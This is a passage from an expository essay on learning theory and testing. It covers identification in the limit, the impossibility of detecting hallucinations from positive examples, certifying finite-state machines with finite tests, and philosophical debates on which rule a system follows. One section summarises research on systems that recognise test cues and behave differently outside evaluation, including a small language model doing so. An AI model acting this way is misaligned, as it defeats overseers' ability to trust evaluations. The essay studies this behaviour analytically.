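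Given the tell-tales, a learner can identify the class by naming the first Lᵢ on the list that contains all the data so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. Suppose K is the target and Lⱼ is a different set earlier on the list. If K has a member outside Lⱼ, that member eventually appears and rules out Lⱼ. If K lies inside Lⱼ, the tell-tale for Lⱼ never appears in full, because K would then be a smaller set in the class containing that tell-tale, which the definition of a tell-tale rules out. The learner therefore settles on the first entry for K.

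*Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) adds a condition, often omitted from short statements of the theorem, that the learner must have access to the tell-tales. If the learner has to be a computer program, it is not enough for the tell-tales to exist. Li and Zhang (2026) have formalised Gold's model and Angluin's characterisation in *GenLimitLib*, using Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

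The standard example of a class that fails the condition contains every finite set of positive numbers and the set of all positive numbers. Each finite set can serve as its own tell-tale, but the full set has none, because any finite set T proposed as one is itself a smaller member of the class. So no learner can identify the class from text, although one could identify the finite sets alone.

Letting a learner name several sets at once does not generally solve the problem. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) considers learners that succeed if the target is on their list of guesses. It describes a class on which every learner with two guesses fails on either the set of all integers or a set of all integers but one. An adversary decides which of these sets to use by watching the learner's guesses.

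### Judging outputs from true examples

So far the judge has mostly watched a learner's hypotheses. It might instead check whether a system's outputs are right once they have stopped changing. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, where "hallucination" means any output outside the set of correct statements.

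In their model, an adversary chooses a target K from a countable list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, … and a set G, which contains everything the system can output. G does not have to be on the list. The judge receives a text for K, one true example at a time, and after each example may ask finitely many questions of the form "is x in G?" It can also check whether any string belongs to any Lᵢ. It then gives the verdict "right", meaning that G lies inside K, or "wrong", meaning that G has a member outside K. The judge succeeds if, for every K on the list, every text for K and every G, its verdicts are correct from some point on. Its time and computing power are unlimited, apart from the finite number of questions at each step.

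Karbasi and colleagues prove that a judge can succeed exactly when a learner can identify the list of candidates from text. Their proof converts a learner into a judge and vice versa.

To turn a learner into a judge:

1. Pass each example to the learner, which guesses some candidate Lᵢ.
2. After t examples, check the first t strings in a fixed list of all possible strings.
3. Say "wrong" if one of them is in G but not in Lᵢ, and "right" otherwise.

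From some point on, the learner's guess is K. If G lies inside K, the judge then finds no mistake and always says "right". If G has a member outside K, that member has a finite position in the list of strings, so the judge's check eventually reaches it, and after that the judge always says "wrong".

The reverse direction uses the judge on the candidates themselves:

1. After t examples, take the first t candidates and discard any that lack one of the examples.
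2. For each remaining candidate Lᵢ, run a copy of the judge with G = Lᵢ, as though Lᵢ were the set of outputs on trial.
3. Guess the first candidate that the judge calls "right", or any candidate if there is none.

Every candidate that comes before K on the list is eventually eliminated. If a candidate does not contain all of K, some example eventually rules it out. If it contains K and is larger, no example rules it out, but the judge eventually calls it "wrong" for good because it has members outside K. Only finitely many candidates come before K, so at some point all of them have been eliminated. K contains all the examples, and the judge eventually calls it "right" for good, so the guess settles on K.

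In the second construction, the judge's role is to rule out candidates that are too large. Examples alone can rule out every candidate that is too small or only partly overlaps the target.

### An adversary against the judge

A judge fails, for example, on the class made up of all finite sets of positive numbers and the full set of positive numbers. Let G be the full set. The correct verdict is then "right" if K is also the full set and "wrong" if K is finite.

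The adversary starts by presenting 1 and keeps repeating it until the judge says "wrong". It then presents 2 and repeats that until the judge says "wrong" again, then moves to 3, and so on. There are two ways this can go:

- At some number n, the judge never says "wrong" again. The text then contains only 1 to n, so K is finite. The correct verdict is "wrong", but the judge says "right" forever.
- The judge says "wrong" again after every new number. The text then contains every positive number, so K is the full set. The correct verdict is "right", but the judge says "wrong" infinitely often.

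The judge fails either way. It learns nothing by asking about G, since every answer is yes, or by checking the candidates, since it already knows what they contain.

The same strategy defeats a judge who must decide whether Program 1 ever accepts a string it should reject, when the teacher may have meant the even-a rule or any of its truncated versions. If the teacher meant Program 4's rule, Program 1 accepts too many strings, but no example from the text can show this.

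The opposite mistake is easy to detect. If the teacher meant the full rule, the text eventually includes the string of 22 a's. Program 4 rejects it, so the judge knows that Program 4 does not compute the target. Karbasi and colleagues do not count this as a mistake, since their definition requires only that G stay inside K, and a system that never outputs anything passes. Positive examples can give final evidence that a system leaves something out, but not that it includes too much.

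Producing correct outputs can be much easier than judging them. Suppose a class contains the set of all positive numbers and, for each n, the set of all even numbers plus the first n odd numbers. A system that outputs only even numbers is correct on every one of these targets. But the full set has no tell-tale, because any finite collection of positive numbers also fits inside one of the smaller sets, so no judge can succeed on this class for every G. *Language Generation in the Limit* showed that some generator works for every countable list of infinite candidate languages, including lists on which no judge can succeed for every G.

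A generator's task becomes harder if it must cover all the unseen members of the target as well as avoid mistakes. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that for most collections of languages, a large class of generators cannot do both. The class includes models that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Karbasi and colleagues suggest an easier question for future work, which is whether a judge can decide if the density of mistakes exceeds some threshold. For the class of finite sets plus the full set, no judge can do this for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose G is the full set. If K is finite, all but finitely many members of G are mistakes, so their density is 1. If K is also the full set, the density is 0. The adversary described above prevents any judge from telling these two cases apart. A judge may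 still be able to decide the question for other classes that fail Angluin's condition.

A finite record also cannot establish how often a system errs in the long run. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) defines a generator's error rate by the fraction of steps on which it errs, as the number of steps goes to infinity. A generator with a rate of 0 can still make infinitely many mistakes, provided they become rare enough. The first million steps have no effect on this rate, so a generator that makes no mistakes in them could still have any error rate.

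### Adding labelled examples

If the judge has an informant, the problem is always solvable in the limit. Karbasi and colleagues use a judge that outputs "right" until it sees a string labelled "no" that is in G, and "wrong" from then on. If G lies inside K, no such string exists, so the judge always outputs "right". If G contains a string outside K, that string eventually appears labelled "no", and the judge switches to "wrong".

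This judge changes its verdict at most once, from "right" to "wrong", when it finds a mistake. Because a verdict of "right" always remains open to revision, the result gives no way to certify that a system is right. To certify this from finitely many tests, the judge needs a further assumption about the system, such as a limit on its size.

The judge also does not use the list of candidates. It works for any target because the informant eventually labels every string. A human expert could not label every string. The theorem also gives no estimate of how many labels the judge needs before it finds a mistake. Karbasi and colleagues list the number of negative examples needed as an open question.

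Karbasi and colleagues see their two theorems as support for training methods that use human feedback, and as an explanation of why language models are poor at detecting hallucinations without it. The theorems show how much a "no" label can add, but how far the negative result applies to real systems depends on the candidates. Any finite list of candidates satisfies Angluin's condition, because each candidate has a tell-tale made up of one member missing from each smaller rival. A judge who has narrowed the possibilities to a finite list can therefore succeed from true examples alone. With an infinite list, success depends on which class of candidates it contains, and nobody has shown which class best represents the possible sets of true statements about the world. The assumption that the examples arrive in the worst possible order matters less, since Karbasi and colleagues say that their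 results also hold for examples drawn at random.

### The multiples of i

The paper's illustration of the negative result is mistaken. The paper claims that no judge can succeed when the candidates are the sets Lᵢ of multiples of i, but the divisor learner identifies these sets.

A simpler learner guesses Lₘ, where m is the smallest number seen so far. The smallest member of Lᵢ is i itself, so the guess is correct from the moment i appears. In Angluin's terms, {i} is a tell-tale for Lᵢ, because any Lⱼ that contains i also contains every multiple of i and so cannot be a proper subset of Lᵢ.

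By the paper's theorem, a judge can therefore succeed on this class. After t examples, it takes the smallest number m seen so far and checks whether any number from 1 to t is in G but not a multiple of m. The paper considers the target L₂ with two possible sets of outputs, L₄ and L₃. Once 2 has appeared, the judge finds no mistake in L₄, since every multiple of 4 is even, but in L₃ it finds 3, which is odd, once t is at least 3.

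The example illustrates a smaller point that Karbasi and colleagues make later in the paper. L₁, the set of all positive numbers, is compatible with every text in this class, so a learner that only discards candidates contradicted by the data can never rule it out. Choosing the smallest compatible set solves the problem for this class. The class of finite sets plus the full set has no such solution, so it illustrates the theorem better. The theorem's proof does not depend on the example.

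Such errors are not unusual in a young field. Li and Zhang catalogued 405 claims from 30 papers on language generation and identification, and judged that 14, as stated, were inconsistent or contradicted.

### Which negative examples help

An automatic checker might reduce the need for expert labels. In mathematics, for instance, a proof checker can reject any invalid proof. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies generators with a perfect checker of this kind. It distinguishes the set F of statements that pass the checker from a smaller set H of statements that mathematicians would find valuable. The generator is given examples from H and can check whether any given statement is in F. It has to learn to produce all the unseen members of H and nothing else.

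They prove that the checker does not make this possible for any additional collections. When several candidates for H share the same F, Angluin's condition still determines whether the generator can succeed, because the checker's negative examples all lie outside F, where the candidates already agree. By contrast, Kalavasis and colleagues show that a generator given negative examples of the target itself can succeed for every countable collection.

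The adversary argument gives the same result for a judge. Let F be the set of all positive numbers, and let the possible targets again be every finite set and the full set. The checker accepts every number, so a judge who consults it learns nothing new, and the adversary can proceed as before. If K is {1, 2, 3} and G is the full set, the judge needs someone to label 4 or some larger number as wrong.

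## What can a finite set of tests certify about untested inputs?

A judge with an informant eventually reaches the correct verdict, but can never declare a verdict of "right" final. Anyone who has to approve a system needs an answer after a definite number of tests. Suppose training is over, so the learner is a fixed program, and the judge knows the target and can ask the learner about any string. Then what correct answers on finitely many strings prove about the rest depends on what the judge already knows about the program.

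### Moore's theorem

In 1956, Edward F. Moore considered a judge who knows almost nothing. He studied finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of states and move from one to another as they read each letter. In the simplest kind, some states are accepting, and the machine accepts a string if it finishes in one of them. Program 1 is a two-state machine of this kind, with one state for each value of its bit.

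Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other machines that would have produced the same results. Some further experiment would distinguish these machines from the first, but still other machines would match the results of that experiment too. Fields (2012) explains in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* that the states and moves a judge has observed may make up the whole machine or only part of a larger one. Observation can establish a minimum number of states for a machine, but never a maximum.

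It is easy to construct a rival that passes the same tests. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that a machine can copy the original on inputs up to the length of the longest test and behave differently on longer ones. Program 4 does this with Program 1.

Moore drew his conclusion for "a completely unknown machine", so it may not hold for a judge who knows even one general fact about the machine.

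### A limit on the number of states

Suppose the judge knows that the learner is a machine with at most 10 states. If two machines with m and n states accept different sets, there is a string of at most m + n − 2 letters that one accepts and the other rejects. The even-a rule needs 2 states, so a learner that gets the rule wrong must make a mistake on some string of at most 10 + 2 − 2 = 10 letters. If the learner answers all 2,047 such strings correctly, the judge can certify that it will be right on every longer string too.

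*Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) proves the bound by sorting states into groups and splitting the groups in rounds.

1. Put the states of both machines in one pool, which then holds m + n states. After round i, two states are in the same group if no string of at most i letters leads to acceptance from one and rejection from the other.
2. Round 0 uses only the empty string, so it produces two groups, the accepting states and the rest. If either group were empty, the machines would both accept everything or both accept nothing, and they would not differ.
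3. In each later round, two states in the same group separate if some letter takes them to states in different groups.
4. If one round splits no group, no later round will, because the splits in each round depend only on the groups that already exist.
5. There can never be more than m + n groups. Starting from two, at most m + n − 2 rounds can split anything.
6. The machines accept different sets, so some string separates their starting states. These two states must therefore be in different groups by round m + n − 2, which means that a string of at most that length separates them.

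A cruder argument involves running the two machines side by side and counting pairs of states. Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues (2011) note in *Remarks on Separating Words* that this gives a bound of mn − 1, which here would mean testing more than a million strings of up to 19 letters. They also note that m + n − 2 is the best possible bound in general.

The even-a rule shows why the judge cannot stop at nine letters. Suppose a learner tracks odd and even correctly, except that it switches from odd to even once nine b's have followed the last a. It needs 10 states: one for an even count, and nine for an odd count followed by zero to eight b's. It gets only one of the 2,047 strings wrong, the ten-letter string of an a followed by nine b's.

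The bound also lets a judge infer a machine's minimum size from the length of the shortest string it gets wrong. A machine with m states that breaks the even-a rule must do so on some string of at most m letters. Program 4 makes its first mistake at 21 letters, so it has at least 21 states. The smallest machine for its set has 41, because it must track both length and parity. A judge who is sure of the 10-state limit can therefore rule out Program 4 without testing a 21-letter string.

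By Moore's theorem, testing can't establish the limit on a learner's number of states. The judge has to get it from knowing how the learner was built, and a correct learner may not satisfy it. Program 2 is always right, but its count can grow forever, so it has no limit on its states and the judge can't certify it this way. A network that carries ten 16-bit numbers from one letter to the next has a limit of 2¹⁶⁰ states, but no one can test strings as long as that limit requires. The certificate also covers only answers, so it doesn't distinguish Program 1 from Program 3, which has four states and passes all 2,047 tests too.

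### Fewer strings and more states

Testing every short string is wasteful. In the 1970s, M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow independently found a way to use the target's structure to choose which strings to test. Each test has three parts. The first brings the target to one of its states and may then add one more letter. The second is any string with no more letters than the number of extra states the learner may have. The third distinguishes the target's states.

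For the even-a rule, the first part can be the empty string, a, b, aa or ab. The second part can have up to eight letters, because the learner may have eight more states than the target. The third part is unnecessary, since the target accepts in one state and rejects in the other. This gives 1,535 different strings instead of 2,047.

The saving is much greater for larger targets. If the alphabet has two letters, the target 100 states and the learner at most 102, the judge would have to test every string of up to 200 letters, which is more than 10⁶⁰ strings. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) puts the number of tests in Chow's method at the order of n²kᵉ⁺¹, where n is the number of states in the target, k the number of letters and e the number of extra states. In this example, that comes to about 80,000.

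The method's weakness is the exponent e + 1, because with two letters every extra state doubles the number of tests. A limit of 41 states, just high enough to admit Program 4, would raise the number of strings for the even-a rule from 1,535 to about 3.3 trillion. Vaandrager and Melse doubt that a judge who cannot see inside a program can usually justify a low limit, because each yes-or-no variable a programmer adds can double the number of states.

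They propose a different assumption, which limits how far away the learner's states can be. The judge picks a short list of strings, usually one for each state of the target, and assumes that the learner can reach each of its states by reading a string on the list followed by at most k more letters. For the even-a rule, the list can be the empty string and a. With k = 8, the same 1,535 strings are enough, but the learner may now have up to 767 states.

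The tests are enough in this case because they reach every state the learner has and check at each one that another *a* reverses the answer and another *b* leaves it unchanged. If both are true at every state, the learner is right on every string. Program 4 still does not meet the assumption, because it reaches some of its states only after 20 letters.

Vaandrager and Melse prove that several standard methods, including Chow's, already produce tests that work under this weaker assumption. They also give counterexamples showing that three other methods, which work assuming a limit on the number of states, can fail under the weaker assumption.

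### Separating a program from its rivals

Limiting the number of states is only one way to specify which programs the learner might be. In 1982, Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin distinguished two notions of correctness in testing. *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* (Bergadano and Gunetti, 1996) gives the corresponding definitions of a good test set.

In the first, there is one correct program C. A test set is reliable for a program P if agreement between P and C on all the tests implies that they agree everywhere. A reliable set with at most one input always exists. If P is correct, the empty set is reliable because P and C already agree everywhere. If P is wrong, a single input on which P and C disagree is enough, such as 21 b's for Program 4. But choosing between these sets requires knowing whether P is correct, which is what the tester wanted to find out.

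In the second, the tester does not have the correct program but has a set of alternatives that includes it. A test set is adequate for P if every alternative that differs from P anywhere also differs from it on some test. The definition works equally well if P is the target and the alternatives are programs the learner might have acquired. How many tests the judge needs depends heavily on the alternatives:

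| Program P | Alternatives | Adequate tests |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | Versions that reject all strings of more than 5, 10 or 20 letters | The string of 21 b's |
| Program 1 | All machines with at most 10 states | The 1,535 strings above |
| Program 1 | Versions with a cut-off at any length | No finite set |
| Program 4 | Program 1 and versions with a cut-off at any length | The strings of 20 b's and 21 b's |

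The last two rows involve the same family of programs. Two answers identify Program 4, because accepting 20 b's rules out every lower cut-off, and rejecting 21 b's rules out Program 1 and every higher cut-off. No finite number of answers identifies Program 1.

Elaine Weyuker (1983) proposed judging a set of tests by giving the tests and the program's outputs to a learner and seeing what program it infers. The tests are adequate if the inferred program is equivalent to both the original program and the specification. They are "program adequate" if it matches only the original, and "specification adequate" if it matches only the specification.

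This definition depends on the choice of learner. A learner that always guesses the even-a rule would make an empty test set adequate for Program 1. Bergadano and Gunetti avoid the problem by requiring finite identification, which needs a set of examples that no other program in the class fits. A test set is therefore adequate for a program exactly when a learner can finitely identify the program from it.

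Identifying a rule in the limit does not guarantee that a finite set of tests can certify it. In *A Recursion Theoretic Approach to Program Testing*, Cherniavsky and Smith (1987) looked for finite samples that distinguish a function from every other function computed by the programs in a given set. According to Bergadano and Gunetti, they found many simple classes that a learner can Ex-identify even though some members have no adequate finite test set. The even-a rule and its cut-off versions form such a class. Cherniavsky and Smith also considered a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program will halt. A learner with this device could Ex-identify every computable function, but the testing problems they studied would be no easier, because knowing which programs halt does not create a finite sample where none exists.

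When the set of alternatives is finite, a learner can help build the test set. Bergadano and Gunetti's procedure uses the learner to find an alternative that fits the tests so far, finds an input on which that alternative differs from P, and adds the input to the tests. It stops when no alternative that fits the tests differs from P. With cut-offs at 5, 10 and 20 letters, it might choose 6 b's, then 11 b's, then 21 b's, although the last test alone would have been enough. The procedure has to recognise when an alternative is equivalent to P, which no general method can do. The implemented version limits the time it spends searching for a difference, so its tests may miss one that takes longer to find.

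Testers often create alternatives by planting small faults in copies of the program. The survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) describes scoring a set of tests by the percentage of faulty copies it exposes, excluding copies equivalent to the original. Suppose one copy of Program 1 starts its bit at 1, another flips it at every letter, a third never flips it, and a fourth accepts when the bit is 1. The empty string, a and b expose all four, for a score of 100%. Program 4 also passes these three tests, as does a program that rejects exactly the strings that contain an a.

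In the 1970s, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart hoped for a general criterion that would make a successful test conclusive. They required that a program pass either all the test sets that meet the criterion or none of them, and that for every error, at least one of these sets expose it. A program that passes any one of the sets therefore has no errors. Zhu and colleagues report that no computable criterion meets both requirements.

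### Random tests

A judge who knows nothing about the learner's size can still estimate how often the learner makes mistakes. Suppose the judge draws each test independently from the same distribution of strings, and the learner's error rate on that distribution is p. The probability that the learner passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1% and n is 3,000, this probability is just under 5%. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the judge can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%.

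In general, n tests without a failure give a limit of about 3/n on the error rate, at the same level of confidence. A limit of one error in a million would need about three million tests. The 95% means that a learner with an error rate above the limit would pass less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a learner that passed is good, because that also depends on how common bad learners are.

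The result applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. If the judge chooses a length from 1 to 20 at random and then picks each letter at random, Program 4 will pass any number of tests. If the lengths go up to 40, half the strings are past its cut-off and it is wrong on half of those, so its chance of passing 20 tests is about 0.3%. Zhu and colleagues call random testing "representative" when the distribution matches the program's actual use, but a judge may not know what that use will be.

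A low error rate on random inputs also gives little protection against someone who chooses the inputs. Moore used machines that work like combination locks to show how hard some faults are to find. In a version for the even-a rule, the learner follows the rule unless a string begins with one particular sequence of 30 letters. Its answer is then always wrong, so anyone who knows the sequence can cause a mistake every time. On random strings of at least 30 letters, the learner makes a mistake about once in a billion, and 3,000 tests have about a 1 in 358,000 chance of revealing the fault.

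This learner needs only 32 states. A judge who knew that could certify the even-a rule by Chow's method, but would need more than six billion strings. Random testing needs far fewer strings because it only bounds the average error rate and does not determine which inputs, if any, produce errors.

### When the system can recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that the learner answers a string the same way whether or not it is being tested. Programs 1 to 4 do this because they respond only to the letters. A language model also receives instructions and other context, some of which may indicate that it is being tested.

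Santos-Grueiro (2026) gives a theorem about such systems in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. Each hypothesis θ about what the system is really doing determines a policy π(a | h, z), the probability of action a given the interaction so far, h, and any further information, z, that is correlated with being tested. The theorem has three premises:

1. The judge observes behaviour on only a finite set of interactions.
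2. The possible hypotheses include some whose policies depend on z.
3. Two different hypotheses have policies that agree on all the observed interactions and disagree on others.

Under these premises, no test within the judge's procedure can tell apart the two hypotheses in the third premise. The two policies give every action the same probability throughout the tests, so every possible test record has the same probability under both policies, and no rule for reading the record can distinguish them.

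Mathematically, the theorem does not go beyond Moore's result. Its third premise assumes that a rival passing the tests exists, which is what Moore proved for finite-state machines. The proof does not use the second premise. Programs 1 and 4 satisfy the first and third premises, and the conclusion, if the judge tests only strings of up to 20 letters. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem illustrative and says it is not a universal impossibility result.

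In Moore's setting, a further experiment can always expose a given rival, but the signal z can make this impossible. Suppose a learner follows Program 1 when it receives a sign that it is being tested, and rejects every string otherwise. If every test carries the sign, the learner will pass them all, however long the strings are. We can treat the sign as an extra letter at the start of the string, say t for a test and u for ordinary use. The learner then needs only a handful of states, so it satisfies a 10-state limit, but knowing the limit does not help a judge who can never submit a string that begins with u.

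The theorem applies even if the system is not trying to deceive anyone. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes a system that responds to such cues because it has overfitted to the tests from one that uses the cues to pursue different goals in different contexts. The theorem covers both because they can behave the same way during the tests.

In one simulation, two agents had to cross a grid without stepping on dangerous squares. Over 100,000 test runs, each failed about 0.01% of the time. When a visual cue that had appeared in every test was sometimes missing, one agent failed on 0.024% of runs and the other on 48%. Santos-Grueiro also showed with a small language model that a system can consistently behave one way when there is an explicit sign of evaluation and another way when there isn't.

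The paper gives a bound on how far behaviour can differ between tests and use. Let R be whether the system is in a test or in use, each with probability one half, and let Z be everything the system can observe. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R. It is 0 if Z reveals nothing and about 0.69, in natural units, if Z settles the matter. If V is the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any set of actions, then

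V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

The same argument limits the difference in error rates, provided that whether an answer is wrong depends only on the answer and what the system observed. If I(Z; R) is 0.005, the two error rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. That is far too much for a judge who has used 3,000 tests to put an upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 percentage points would require I(Z; R) to be at most 0.0000005. The actual difference may be much smaller than the bound, but the judge could not rely on that without knowing more about the system.

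A judge can avoid the problem by checking a random sample of the answers that the system has already given in ordinary use. The system had no information about which answers the judge would pick, so the statistical bound applies to its behaviour in use during the sampled period. The judge needs some way to find the correct answers, and discovers any mistakes only after the system has made them.

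## What makes one rule, and not another with the same outputs, the rule a system follows?

Programs 1, 2 and 3 give the same answer on every string of a's and b's, so a judge cannot tell them apart even with a random sample of answers from ordinary use. Before looking for the learner's procedure, the judge needs to know what would make one description of that procedure true and another, with the same outputs, false. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly using examples of people who speak a language or add numbers.

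### Fitting and guiding

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) imagines two grammars of English that allow exactly the same infinite set of sentences. One is an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and the other is a streamlined one by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Two Danish schools each teach a different one, and the boys from both end up sounding alike.

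For Quine, a grammar fits people's behaviour if it describes that behaviour truly, and guides it if it helps cause it. He adds that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. Both grammars fit the behaviour of every boy, but each guides only half of them. Both also fit the behaviour of native English speakers without guiding it, because native speakers obey the grammars only in the sense that a falling stone obeys the law of falling bodies.

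On Quine's account, a rule guides behavior only if it causes the behavior and whoever follows it can state it. Program 1 meets only the first condition, because its instructions cause its answers but it cannot state them. Quine was worried about a similar middle case in people. Chomsky held that native speakers follow a particular system of rules without being able to state it, so that one of two equivalent grammars can be right and the other wrong.

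Quine asked what evidence could show which of two rules with the same outputs a speaker follows. Suppose two grammars generate the same sentences, but one divides the sentence ABC into AB and C and the other divides it into A and BC, much as Johnson's two grammars bracket aaaa differently. Speakers' verdicts on which sentences are correct cannot decide between them. Asking speakers which division is real does not help either, because we do not understand the question until we have a test for its answer.

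Quine argues that an appeal to simplicity also fails. If every rival to the simplest grammar is hopelessly complicated, linguists can just choose the simplest one, as they always have, and claiming that speakers have it in mind adds nothing. The claim has content only if there are several manageable grammars to choose from.

Quine wanted someone to connect the choice between rules with the same outputs to observable dispositions beyond verdicts on sentences, such as a readiness to accept some transformations or inferences and not others. He did not declare the choice meaningless, and he allowed that such an inquiry might convince him.

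### Chomsky's reply

*Noam Chomsky* (Hornstein 1998) distinguishes underdetermination from indeterminacy. Evidence underdetermines a theory if it also fits rival theories, which happens throughout science. Indeterminacy means that there is no right choice between them. Chomsky took Quine to be claiming that linguistics has this second, worse problem.

According to Chomsky, Quine arrived at indeterminacy by assuming, without evidence, that children learn language through conditioning and simple induction from similarities. Without that assumption, he argued, choosing between equivalent grammars is hard only in the way that science is generally hard. Chomsky also rejected the demand that speakers be conscious of their rules, suggesting that no one could want more than a theory that perfectly described how sound waves reaching the ear lead to comprehension.

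Cain (2005), in *Confronting Philosophical Objections to Chomskyan Linguistics*, thinks it is no answer to Quine to observe that evidence is always incomplete, because he reads Quine as holding that there is no fact about which grammar a speaker has. Quine's 1970 paper is more guarded than Cain suggests, since it mostly asks for criteria. But on either reading Chomsky needs to explain what would make a grammar true of a speaker, and Cain agrees with critics who find Chomsky's explanations too brief. Cain himself appeals to the causal workings of the part of the brain responsible for language. He compares this part to the heart, which has its function only because of its connections to other organs, but which scientists can study in relative isolation.

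Chomsky's position is correct for the toy programs. Program 1 stores one bit and Program 3 stores two, whether or not anybody could discover this from their outputs. It is harder to know what the corresponding fact would be in a brain, where nobody wrote the program.

### Evans's hundred sentences

Gareth Evans suggested in 1981 what that fact might be. Wright (1986) presents and criticises his proposal in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* Evans imagined a language with ten names, ten predicates and no other words. Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. If *a* names John and *F* means "is bald", the sentence *Fa* is true exactly when John is bald.

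A language with ten names and ten predicates has 100 sentences, each combining one name with one predicate. One theory of the language has 100 axioms, one giving the meaning of each sentence. Another has 21 axioms: ten for the names, ten for the predicates, and one stating that a sentence is true when the predicate applies to the thing named. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, and because the language is finite, there are no untested sentences on which they might later disagree.

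Evans did not think that speakers believe the axioms. He compared a speaker's grasp of an axiom to the state of a rat that avoids a food because it once made the rat sick. We might casually say the rat believes the food is poisonous, but this "belief" only keeps it away from the food. A person with the same belief could also warn their family, or take small daily doses to build up resistance. A speaker's grasp of the axiom for *a* is limited like the rat's state, because the speaker uses it only to understand sentences that contain *a*.

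Evans therefore defined "tacit knowledge" as a disposition. A speaker tacitly knows that *a* names John if and only if they have a disposition that works as follows for every predicate Φ and every property ψ:

if the speaker tacitly knows that Φ applies to exactly the things that are ψ, and hears Φ*a*, they judge that Φ*a* is true exactly when John is ψ.

The definition for predicates has the same form. Evans also required an underlying state that causes the judgements. A speaker who fits the list theory has 100 such states, one for each sentence, while a speaker who fits the compositional theory has 20, one for each word. In the compositional case, two states help explain the response to any given sentence, and each state contributes to ten sentences.

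Competent speakers of both kinds give identical answers, but they should differ while they are learning and after they lose something:

| Event | Speaker with 100 separate states | Speaker with a state for each word |
|---|---|---|
| They learn the 19 sentences that contain *a* or *F* | They still have to learn the other 81 | They understand the other 81 at once |
| Damage destroys one state | They lose one sentence | They lose the ten sentences containing one word |

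This largely meets Quine's demand, since the patterns are observable and do not consist of verdicts by a competent speaker. Evans thought that an account of the speaker's nervous system would be decisive. Wright believes that the patterns of learning and loss would instead determine which account of the nervous system we accepted.

The same pattern of errors may still have several explanations. If Program 3's record of the b's sticks at "even", the program accepts exactly the strings of even length. Program 1 accepts the same strings if a fault makes it flip its bit at every letter. A judge who saw only the faulty answers could not tell which program had broken.

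### The mirror requirement

Martin Davies developed Evans's idea into a general requirement that the causal structure inside the speaker match the structure of derivations in the theory. If the theory derives the meanings of ten sentences from one axiom, a single state inside the speaker must help explain the speaker's understanding of all ten.

Davies also considered a theory with 20 axioms instead of 21. It has no separate axiom for combining words, because each predicate's axiom includes the combination. The axiom for *F*, for example, covers *F* followed by any name. The subtitle of his 1987 article asks whether "a 5 % difference" like this can matter. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) explains that Davies distinguishes the two theories by how speakers revise their understanding. Suppose speakers come to use every sentence as a denial, so that *Fa* now means that John is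 not bald. A speaker with the 21-axiom theory can reinterpret all 100 sentences by changing the combining axiom, while a speaker with the 20-axiom theory has to change the axiom for each of the ten predicates.

Revision also helps with a difficulty that Davies raised himself. He imagined a speaker who stores the list theory's 100 results in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient feed the cells, and when the supply fails, the speaker loses the same groups of sentences as someone who had lost the entry for a word. The pattern of loss fits the compositional theory, but the speaker has only a list. In Davies's view, the nutrient supply does not count because it is insensitive to the information in the cells. If the speaker learned that *a* names Harry and not John, they would have to correct ten cells separately, whereas a speaker with a single state for *a* would need only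 one correction.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that this is enough. Another arrangement like the nutrient supply might also imitate the pattern of revision. To exclude every such case, Davies would need to explain what makes a causal process a use of information, which the essay doubts he can do. For a judge, the nutrient case shows that abilities that fail together may share a supply rather than a rule.

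### Wright's objections

Wright agrees that data on learning and loss would be highly significant, but denies that they favour the 21 axioms. A theorist could explain the same data without any axiom about what *a* means, by keeping the list of 100 meanings and adding a causal claim, for example that a single brain state helps to explain the speaker's competence with every sentence containing *a*.

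Wright also points out that Evans matched 21 axioms with only 20 states. The axiom for combining names with predicates has no disposition of its own, because speakers with the right dispositions for names and predicates already combine them correctly. Yet the theory cannot work without that axiom. Evans's definitions are also circular, since tacit knowledge of a name presupposes tacit knowledge of predicates, and vice versa. Wright concedes that understanding one word depends on understanding others, but he expects a description of a disposition to identify its trigger without circularity.

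In his chapter *Tacit Knowledge* (1997), Miller answers the complaint about the axioms' subject matter by arguing that any theory that must deliver the correct meanings to succeed is a theory of meaning. He also defends the mirror requirement and argues that Wright's alternative to Evans's account presupposes that requirement.

The alternative starts from the example of homing pigeons. To explain how they find their way home, we would first work out, by reasoning alone, a program that could do it from the cues a pigeon can sense. We would then investigate empirically whether the pigeon embodies that program. The program's axioms would not have to correspond one to one with states of the brain. Wright admits that what it is for a system to "embody" information still needs to be clarified.

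Wright's main objection matters less to a judge than to a philosopher of language. The list of meanings plus a claim about shared causes already describes a speaker with one state for each word, which is enough for a judge who wants to know how the speaker works. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that tacit knowledge is not knowledge at all, because speakers need not grasp the axioms. That conclusion also matters less to a judge, because even if it is right, it doesn't affect the claim about causes.

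### Kripke's sceptic

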